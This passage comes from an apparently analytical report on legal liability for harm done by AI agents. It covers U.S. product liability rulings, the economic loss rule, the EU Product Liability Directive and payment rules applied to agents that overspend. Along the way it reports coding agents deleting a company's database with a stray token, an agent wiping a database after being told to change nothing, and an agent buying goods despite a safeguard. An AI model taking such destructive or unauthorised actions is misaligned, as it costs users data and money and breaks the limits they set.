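The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the Character.AI app was a service, not a product. Conway noted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but she distinguished them from the design of the app that delivers them. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, had no reporting mechanism and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose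 from design choices like these. She cited a 2022 Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product after someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver.

The distinction between design and content should help people harmed by AI agents. A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words when the words did the harm, but a command that deletes a storage volume is much less like an idea or an opinion. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept that at that stage. An agent vendor would have even more trouble defending a deletion as free speech.

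Conway's reasoning about Google matters to model providers. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway replied that a component's maker can be liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and intellectual property, and had supplied computing power without which the app could not exist. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to what Google had made public.

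The model in a coding agent is a component in the same sense. If Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to use stray tokens was a defect, PocketOS could argue that Anthropic is liable because its component caused the loss. PocketOS would have a harder time showing that Anthropic took a substantial part in building Claude into Cursor, because a company that offers every developer the same model on the same terms is less involved than Google allegedly was.

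Conway only assumed that the allegations were true, and did not find that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. She dismissed one claim against the remaining defendants, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

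The settlement means no appeals court will review Conway's decision, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents the decision as part of a trend towards asking what software does instead of whether it is tangible. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins for claimants may offer false hope about how such lawsuits will end. Both can be right, because getting past a motion to dismiss is much easier than proving a defect. An early win still gives a defendant a reason to settle, and a settlement may be worth more to a claimant than a precedent.

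Character.AI's chatbots are technically closer to AI agents than Autopilot is, because chatbots and agents are both standalone software built on a language model. But Setzer gave his chatbots no password or authority to act for him. Because the harm was a death, his mother also did not have to overcome the economic loss rule, which is the main obstacle for people who have lost only data or money.

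### CrowdStrike and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule usually bars tort claims for lost money unless the claimant also suffered an injury or property damage. In product cases, damage to the defective product itself does not count as property damage. In 1986, the Supreme Court applied the rule to companies that had chartered oil tankers with faulty turbines. The companies could not sue the manufacturer in tort for repairs and lost income because the turbines had damaged only themselves.

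The main justification is that buyers can protect themselves by contract, for instance by paying more for a better warranty. This makes sense for companies that charter tankers, but less sense for Mara, who cannot negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription.

The rule is meant for customers like Delta Air Lines. Delta used Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that needs deep access to a computer to detect attacks. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers worldwide. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at $550 million, according to Stempel.

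In October 2024, Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product. CrowdStrike replied that Delta was trying to turn a contract dispute into a tort case. It argued that the economic loss rule barred Delta from doing so, according to NBC Philadelphia, and that the contract limited what Delta could recover in any case.

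Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike in May 2025. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that most of Delta's claims survived, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports nearly the opposite. Both report that Delta may pursue its gross negligence and computer trespass claims. Ellerbe also allowed a narrowed fraud claim. The strict product liability claim does not appear among the surviving claims, so the case is unlikely to settle whether software like CrowdStrike's Falcon is a product.

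The gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Judge Ellerbe also cited an admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". If Delta proves these allegations, a jury could find that CrowdStrike was extremely careless.

Delta's trespass claim rests on its allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's computers. Georgia's economic loss rule generally does not bar claims for breach of duties that exist independently of the contract, and the state's computer trespass law creates such a duty. The claim's survival suggests that a customer who gives a program deep access has not necessarily agreed to everything the program's maker does with that access.

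Ellerbe did not fully exempt Delta from the economic loss rule. Delta argued that applying the rule would defeat the parties' intent, but she answered that both were sophisticated businesses that could have contracted out of it.

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike, signed in June 2022, caps liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike expects to owe no more than single-digit millions of dollars under it, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. That would be less than 2% of $550 million. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, so proving gross negligence is Delta's best chance of recovering much more.

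After the ruling, the two sides began exchanging evidence. In mid-2026, CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its financial reporting, still described the lawsuit.

Some of Delta's passengers also sued CrowdStrike over their disrupted flights, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The court held that a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. That law would not stop the car rental businesses from suing over PocketOS's database. Like the passengers, though, those businesses depended on a company whose software supplier they had not chosen.

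Of the three cases, Delta's most resembles an AI agent misusing access. Delta deliberately gave CrowdStrike's software deep access to its systems, the software shut those systems down, and the contract between the companies was an obstacle to compensation. The comparison is weaker on fault. CrowdStrike's employees sent customers the same faulty file, which a single test would allegedly have exposed. An agent may complete a task safely hundreds of times and then delete something, so a vendor could test it carefully and still miss the problem. That makes gross negligence harder to prove, unless the vendor skipped testing or ignored reports that a safeguard had failed.

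Trespass would also be harder to prove. Georgia's statute applies only to someone who uses a computer knowing that they have no authority to do so. People at CrowdStrike decided to send the update, but nobody at Cursor or Anthropic decided to delete PocketOS's volume.

### A deleted business database

If PocketOS sued Cursor or Anthropic for a defective product, much would depend on whether a database is property. The economic loss rule would bar the claim if PocketOS had lost only money, but not if the agent had damaged property other than itself.

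American courts have disagreed about whether harm to data or software counts as damage to physical property, often in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona decided that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming from its computers. In 2003, after customers said AOL's software had disrupted their computers, a federal appeals court decided that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting the wording of insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for product liability.

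The Arizona court's approach suits deleted data better. If a fire had destroyed the server holding the only copy of PocketOS's database, nobody would doubt that the company had lost property. It would be odd to treat the loss differently because a command erased the data and left the server intact. But PocketOS recovered its database, and its remaining costs look much more like pure economic loss.

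Comparative fault could reduce the claim further. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and a jury divided fault as in the Tesla case, with 67% on PocketOS as the user and 33% on its suppliers. In California, a claimant's recovery is reduced by its share of fault, so PocketOS would get $33,000. Under a 2023 Florida law, claimants who are more than half to blame for their own harm recover nothing. The jury in the Tesla case put no blame on Benavides and Angulo, so these rules did not reduce their recovery.

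Cursor's liability cap of perhaps $1,200 would then apply, since a contract can also limit tort claims between the parties. PocketOS might recover more from an uncapped claim against Anthropic over a defective component, provided the court accepted that the model was a product and the database was property.

The rental businesses would probably fail in tort even if PocketOS succeeded, because they mostly lost trade. In 2019, California's highest court refused to let local businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage sue a gas company in negligence after a leak drove away many of their customers. California makes an exception when the parties have a special relationship. In 1979, the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose slow work had kept it from trading, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder knew which restaurant it was working on, whereas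 Cursor and Anthropic presumably knew nothing about the rental businesses.

### A consumer's lost savings

Suppose Mara gives an AI agent access to her $40,000 savings account and asks it to invest $200 a month. The agent instead invests the whole balance at once in a risky fund, which soon loses half its value. Mara has lost $20,000 but suffered no physical injury or property damage.

Mara's product liability claim is harder to win than one over a deleted database. Conway's reasoning might help her show that the agent is a product, and the Tesla verdict might help her argue that the vendor should share the blame. Neither helps her get past the economic loss rule, so she would probably have to rely on her contract with the vendor, which might cap the vendor's liability at $120.

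Mara's more promising claim is that the vendor misled her. Laws against deceptive business practices often let consumers recover lost money, and fraud claims can fall outside the economic loss rule. She would have a good case if the vendor advertised that its agent always asks before making a payment and knew that it sometimes did not. Her case would be much weaker if the vendor had promised nothing.

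A small public failure can help a later claimant prove that a company knew about a problem, even if nobody would sue over the failure itself. For example, an OpenAI agent bought a reporter $31 worth of eggs when OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases failed. Haykel points out that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

### Would strict liability make the difference?

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), law professor Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system.

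Calo's condition fits the American rules on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts impose strict liability for these without requiring a defect, but they consider how common the activity is and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger. A judge would probably see little resemblance between blasting and an agent that tidies files. Under product liability law, by contrast, carmakers are strictly liable for defects even though cars are common and extremely useful. If Calo is right, strict liability might still cover defective agents, but not those that cause harm without any defect a claimant can identify.

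Calo also says that negligence is harder for claimants to prove while norms about reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The standard is easier to identify in Delta's lawsuit, because a judge needs no expert to see that a company should test an update before sending it to millions of computers. Nobody has settled how many test runs an agent vendor owes its customers, or how many deletions it may tolerate. Still, Calo thinks negligence claims can push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

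The business groups supporting Tesla fear that broad liability would discourage companies from adding safety features. They call heavy liability for injuries that result from obvious human error an "innovation tax". The worry is fair if a maker that adds one safety feature becomes liable for not adding all the others. But more than four-fifths of the Tesla award was punitive damages, which Florida allows only for deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. A legislature that wanted strict liability without such large awards could limit or exclude punitive damages.

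Anat Lior of Drexel University is less worried about proof. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data. Some agent cases are just as simple. Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing, and it wiped his database. The inference is weaker when the instruction was vague, such as "clean up my files", or when several companies' mistakes combined to cause the loss.

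Lior also thinks frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. They control how a model behaves, and one improvement can protect the users of every product built on it. They can also usually afford to pay. She thinks companies that host or deploy models may deserve some of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm.

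That addition matters in PocketOS's case because Railway's design contributed to the loss. If Anthropic had to compensate the victims first, it would need the right to contribution that IMDA's group discussed. Otherwise Railway and Cursor would have less reason to take their own, cheaper precautions. Axios raises another problem with open models, which a business can build into its own agent and run on a third company's servers. The lab that released the model may have no contract with the business and no way to correct the copy the business uses.

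Neither Calo's prediction nor Lior's proposal addresses the economic loss rule. Even if a state made frontier labs strictly liable for every defective agent, Mara could not recover her $20,000 as long as that state's courts refused to compensate purely financial losses in tort.

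## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes the maker of a defective product strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. This should help someone whose AI agent deletes the family photographs, but it does little for a company that loses its database or for anyone who loses only money.

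### When and where the rules apply

The directive requires the EU's 27 member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. (In May, the EU corrected this date, which was originally 9 December.) Agents already on sale stay under the previous directive, from 1985, so the new rules would not cover the one that deleted PocketOS's database in April.

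An agent can become a new product if its maker modifies it substantially. Broadly, this means changing what it does in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that increases the danger. The change can come from a software update or the system's own continued learning. A vendor that gave an existing chatbot the power to delete files would probably have made a new product, but a vendor that switched to a slightly better model might not have.

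Many states will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve states had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it applies to apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

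In a member state that is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may be difficult if an old statute covers only physical goods.

### Who can be sued

A recital in the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirms that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but create no rights themselves. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice may fall outside the rules. An agent's deletion of data is a clearer case, because the software itself carries out the harmful act.

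Only human beings can claim, and they can choose among several defendants.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it built in | The agent vendor |
| Component maker | Its component is defective and makes the whole product defective | The model provider |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Possibly an American vendor's European subsidiary |
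| Distributor | No responsible company in the EU can be found, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | A reseller |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, but only if it also made the product look like its own or like that of a trader under its control | An app store |

A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, stresses this point. The marketplace in the table is the one where the customer gets the agent. A cloud host or booking site on which the agent acts is not liable for the agent's defects, though it might be liable for defects in its own software. An ordinary user is not liable under the directive.

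A model provider can be liable for a defective component, as under the American rule that Conway applied to Google, but it has a defence if the defect results from the agent's design. Anthropic could argue, for example, that a model which sometimes deletes things is safe enough in a product that asks the user first, and that the vendor left out that step. The vendor cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, so it is usually the safest defendant to sue.

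If the user supplies the model, however, as OpenClaw's users do, the agent's manufacturer does not become responsible for the model just by making it technically possible to connect one. The victim could still sue the model provider directly if the model is itself a product.

When both the vendor and the model provider are liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from either, as in the shared liability that IMDA's group considered. National law governs how much the one that pays can recover from the other. A small software company can protect itself by having the vendor agree in advance not to recover anything from it. A large model provider might get similar protection from a liability cap in its contract with the vendor, because the directive bans such limits only when they are used against victims.

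Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A manufacturer in Tesla's position in *Benavides v. Tesla* would owe the victims the full compensatory damages, not just its 33% share, and would have to pursue the driver for the rest. So a user's poor supervision of an AI agent would not reduce the compensation owed to a stranger the agent harmed. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the claim.

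### Free software

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because lawmakers wanted to avoid discouraging research and innovation. Software is not exempt merely because it is free of charge, so the directive still covers a free trial of a commercial agent. It also covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

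OpenClaw would probably be exempt if a non-profit foundation supplied it without commercial aims. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be liable for defects in the whole product, including those in OpenClaw. Someone harmed by a neighbour's own copy of OpenClaw could claim only against the model provider, if the model was defective, or under national law.

### What makes an agent defective

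A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Like the American consumer-expectation test, this depends on the public's expectations, not the victim's. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and how people can be expected to use it, including predictable misuse such as lapses of concentration. A vendor would therefore have little basis for objecting that a user stopped reading approval requests after receiving a hundred of them.

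Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning in a vendor's terms that its agent may have unintended results would not excuse the vendor if the agent deletes folders without asking.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after it reaches the market. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. In Alice's case, the vendor might have defended a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. That defence is much weaker under the directive, though Alice's victims would still have to show a defect and harm of a type the directive covers.

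The directive still does not require perfect safety, and it sets no acceptable accident rate. If an agent causes one serious accident in a million tasks, a court will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better. The release of a safer version does not prove that the previous one was defective. But a court may infer that a product is defective if another from the same production series has already been proved defective. All users of a version run much the same software, so one successful claim could help many others.

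A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An agent vendor that can update its product at any time keeps that control. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous fault unrepaired may have to pay for the resulting harm.

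### Help with proof

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile a new document, such as a readable account of an agent's logs. Courts must keep requests proportionate and protect trade secrets. The vendor can also request evidence from the user, such as the instructions and settings the user chose.

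The directive's disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the lawsuit. In a case like the Melbourne gym's, a victim who sued the agent's vendor might still need the booking company's logs, and national law would decide whether that company had to produce them.

Courts presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If Mara tells an agent not to touch a folder and it deletes the folder, she has a good argument that it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, courts also presume that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

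A broader presumption helps with technical complexity. If the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, they only have to show that the missing element is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim does not have to explain how the model works. This largely answers the members of IMDA's group who thought fault in an AI system nearly impossible to prove. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the user ordered the deletion.

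Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### Defences that remain

The most important defence for agent vendors may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor cannot rely on not having read the research. If the vendor still controls the software after release, the test also covers what became discoverable later. Anthropic's published reports and the many tests of overstepping would make this defence difficult for a deletion, but it might work for an entirely new kind of failure. Finland plans to continue excluding the defence, while Germany is keeping it for most products.

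A company can also avoid liability by proving that the defect results from complying with the law. Neither its contract terms nor national law may limit or exclude what it owes the victim under the directive, so a $120 cap would have no effect on a covered loss. Consumers do not have to show that the cap is unfair, as they would under the law on unfair terms.

If a vendor compensated a consumer for lost photographs and then used an indemnity to demand the money back from that consumer, it would plainly defeat the ban. The ban might not stop the vendor from recovering from the user what it had paid to a stranger, who would still be compensated in full. The user would then have to rely on the law on unfair terms.

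### Three losses under the directive

Suppose Jonas, who lives in Hamburg, subscribes in January 2027 to a newly released agent and asks it to delete duplicate photographs. The agent also deletes twenty years of family pictures. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so Jonas can claim against the vendor if the agent was defective. A recovery firm charges him €1,200 and saves half of the pictures. He can claim the €1,200. The directive also drops the old rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage, so people can bring smaller claims too.

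The other half is gone, and it has almost no market value. Member states decide whether to compensate non-financial losses, such as distress. German law generally compensates them for injuries to people rather than for lost possessions, so Jonas may get nothing for the pictures that mattered most to him. If he had kept a free backup of everything, he would probably have no financial loss to claim.

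Jonas would lose even the €1,200 if he also used those pictures in his work. The directive excludes data used partly for professional purposes, although it covers a laptop used for both work and leisure as property. The European Parliament and Council justified the narrower rule for data by the risk of too many lawsuits. If Mara lived in Germany, her archive's scans would therefore be excluded. The historian might have a claim over the family letters, but only if the historian did not use them for professional work.

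Suppose a defective agent destroys a Budapest wine merchant's customer database, and the merchant loses €50,000 in sales as a result. If the merchant trades through a company, it cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings. A sole trader cannot claim either, because the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. Both would have to rely on national law or on their contract with the vendor, which may cap the vendor's liability.

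The outcome is less certain if a photo-printing shop's deleted database held its customers' only copies of their pictures. The customers used the pictures privately, but the shop used the files for business, and the directive does not specify whose use matters. The customers' use seems the better test because the directive's purpose is to protect private individuals, but a court could decide otherwise.

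Finally, suppose a consumer asks an agent to book a hotel room for €200, and it books a non-refundable suite for €3,000. The directive does not cover this because it is pure economic loss. Financial losses count only if they result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed private data. A consumer could arguably claim the value of lost cryptocurrency if the agent deleted the only file containing its key, but could not claim it if the agent sent the coins to the wrong person.

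The directive draws this line because, like the American economic loss rule, it deals only with unsafe products and leaves those that merely do their job badly to contract law. The distinction works well for kettles but less well for agents, because spending money is part of what many agents are for, and one that spends too much is dangerous to its user in an ordinary sense of the word.

### What national law still has to do

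The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have left fault-based claims to national law but made them easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

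National law therefore has to deal with lost money, business data and careless users without the directive's rules on disclosure and proof, and the results will differ by country. French law can compensate a purely financial loss that someone causes by fault. Germany's main negligence provision protects interests such as health and property, but not money by itself. A consumer in Lyon might recover the cost of the unwanted suite from a careless vendor, while one in Hamburg would need a contract claim or another legal basis.

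States could make such claims easier, because the directive does not affect liability on other grounds. Denmark is relying on this to keep a rule that requires distributors of defective products to prove they were not at fault. Reed Smith expects disputes over whether that rule is separate enough from the directive, and a state that wrote a similar rule for agent vendors might face the same disputes.

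### Too much liability or too little?

The strongest objection to the directive is its burden on small developers. Januschewsky, who builds apps with Claude Code, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, to small businesses that make their own software. One person can now build and sell an agent in a few weeks, and would then have the same unlimited liability as a multinational. Insurance may help, but an insurer will find it hard to price a new product from a developer with no record. But the victim's loss is the same whoever made the agent, and the exclusion of business data removes many of the largest claims.

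In October, the European Parliament debated whether to go further. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and leaves the manufacturer liable. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

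Kokalari's argument leaves out compensation. Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but those fines do not compensate anyone for lost files. The Act can still help victims indirectly, because a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaks one of the Act's safety rules. That help is limited for now because the EU has delayed a core part of the Act, and many everyday agents may fall outside its strictest rules even after that part takes effect.

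Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for the directive than for a new law. From 9 December, the maker of a defective agent will be liable in much the same way as the maker of a charger. The typical loss from an agent remains uncovered, because agents rarely cause physical damage such as house fires. They mostly waste money and destroy business data, which product liability was never designed to cover. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

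If the directive were extended to business data, a vendor charging €20 a month could owe millions after one deletion at a large company that could have kept a backup, because the directive allows no ceiling on liability. That is a good reason to treat large companies differently from consumers, but a weaker reason to exclude a sole trader like Mara, who buys the same subscription as Jonas.

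## Payments made by an agent

The EU directive does not cover money that an AI agent wastes, such as the €3,000 for the hotel suite. For decades, payment law has divided losses from disputed payments between customers and their banks, without requiring customers to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. But the American rules mainly protect people from thieves, and do much less for someone who willingly gave out a card or password.

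Suppose Mara wants a lamp for her home. She gives an AI agent access to her money and tells it to buy one lamp for under $100. The agent orders ten at $90 each, and the shop charges her $900. Her rights depend partly on whether the agent paid from her bank account or with her credit card.

### If the agent paid from her bank account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what American consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes three tiers of liability. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer leaves an unauthorised transfer on a bank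 statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no limit on losses from later transfers. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Who bears the loss therefore depends on what "unauthorised" means. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, defines a transfer as unauthorised in *§ 1005.2 Definitions* if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the transfer counts as unauthorised only if the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer allowed.

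An official comment applies the exception to a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable". So if Mara had lent her brother her debit card and told him to spend no more than $100, and he had spent $900, the bank would owe her nothing. She would be protected only if he had obtained the card by fraud or robbery.

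Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company, so software is not a person. A court could treat the agent as Mara's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant under the hacking statute. Mara would then have initiated the transfer herself, so it could not be unauthorised and she would bear the loss. Alternatively, the court could attribute the transfer to the agent's vendor, which is a company and therefore a person. Mara never allowed the vendor to spend $900, but if she gave it her bank login, she gave it the means of access, so the exception applies and she still bears the loss.

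Her position would be stronger if the agent had found her banking password in an old file, much as PocketOS's agent found its token. She could then argue that the vendor initiated the transfer and that she had never given it access. She would still have to show that she received no benefit, which would be difficult if she kept the lamps.

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, users who give their login details to a person or an AI agent bear the consequences, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had been told that the permission had ended. The text of Regulation E supports this for ordinary delegation, but does not settle who bears the loss when an agent uses a password it found. No American court appears to have applied the rule to an AI agent yet.

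Mara can limit further losses by telling her bank to refuse the agent's transfers. The exception refers to notice about a "person", which may not include an agent, so she would be wise to change her password as well. She should also have the agent pay from a personal account, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It would not cover her picture archive's account, even if a thief made the transfers.

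### If the agent paid by credit card

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the issuer cannot charge the cardholder anything when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number. The limit also protects businesses, including Mara's archive.

But the definition of unauthorised use is narrower than the one for bank transfers. It excludes any use by a person with actual, implied or apparent authority, so what the shop could reasonably believe matters as well as what Mara allowed. In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995), a court in the District of Columbia confirmed that the $50 limit does not apply to charges made by someone with any of these kinds of authority.

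The court cited a 1991 federal case about a pilot who had permission to buy fuel with a company's card for some flights but also used it for others. The company had to pay for all the fuel because the sellers could not tell the flights apart. Mara's shop is in a similar position because only she and the agent knew about the $100 limit.

Under an official comment on Regulation Z, a cardholder who lets someone use a card is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. The comments leave the question of authority to state law, so the answer could vary by state. Regulation Z defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent may not count as one. If the agent is only a tool, the cardholder has used the card, and the question of someone else's authority does not arise.

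Credit card customers also have a right to dispute billing errors. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines these to include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, for example because it sent the wrong quantity. Mara would have a good claim if the shop had sent twelve lamps, but it sent the ten that her agent ordered.

She could still gain time by disputing the charge. If her written notice arrives within 60 days of the statement, she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer cannot report her as delinquent for doing so. The issuer has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to finish investigating. If it misses the deadline, it generally has to credit her account even if she was wrong.

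Regulation Z also lets a customer who cannot settle a dispute with a shop raise it against the card issuer, subject to limits on the purchase amount and its distance from the customer's home. This would help Mara if the shop had advertised one lamp and charged for a box of ten, but it gives her no claim against a shop that did nothing wrong.

### The shop's refund policy and a chargeback

Returning the lamps is Mara's best chance of recovering her money. If the shop accepts returns, she can send back nine lamps for an $810 refund and lose only the postage, which comes to $72 at $8 per lamp. If it doesn't, US federal law gives her no general right to return them. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates, so it wouldn't help the person with the unwanted suite.

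Some online sellers have added terms denying liability for AI purchases that go wrong, according to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Such a term need not affect a shop's ordinary returns policy, but it makes the shop less likely to make an exception for a customer who blames her AI agent.

Mara could also ask her card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses a payment under the card network's own rules. These rules apply in addition to her legal rights. But the usual grounds, such as fraud by a stranger or goods that did not match their description, do not apply when an honest shop sent what the agent ordered. Even if the chargeback succeeded, the shop could still sue Mara for the price.

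If the agent placed the order from Mara's computer, through her usual account with the shop, the evidence might also make the order look like her own. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 system standardises data for resolving "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made. PYMNTS's *The Prompt Economy Tracker October 2025* (2025) presents the system as part of the groundwork for AI shopping.

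| Route | Likely result | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer rule | The bank refunds nothing | Whether a court would treat the software as Mara's tool or attribute the transfer to its vendor |
| Card rule on unauthorised use | Mara owes the $900 | How state law on apparent authority applies to software |
| Billing error | No error, because the shop sent what the agent ordered | Whether refusing to take delivery would count as not accepting the lamps |
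| Shop's refund policy | $810 back, less postage | Whether the shop accepts returns |
| Chargeback | Probably fails | How the network and the issuer classify an agent's mistake |

Desai and Riedl relied on chargebacks to correct an agent's smaller mistakes, which now looks too optimistic because a chargeback works best when the shop is at fault. Mara's remaining claim is against the vendor, whose contract may cap it at $120. Goodwin thinks the real risk is disputes between users and the companies that initiate payments for them.

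### Tokens for agents

Payment companies have begun replacing the card number an agent uses with a payment token, a safer substitute number that the network can link to that agent and restrict to particular uses. If the agent misuses the token, the issuer can cancel it without replacing the customer's card.

Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme combines tokens with authentication and spending controls for agents that have the customer's permission, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (October 2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards their customers choose.

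American Express has published the most detail about how a purchase would work. According to the French technology site Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), the agent collects the customer's instructions, such as the shop, the product and a maximum budget. The customer then confirms their identity and approves the recorded instructions. American Express creates a "Proof of Intent Token" containing the main limits, and the agent exchanges it for a payment credential to use at the checkout instead of the card number. The company can compare the purchase with the limits before approving it and consult the same record in a later dispute.

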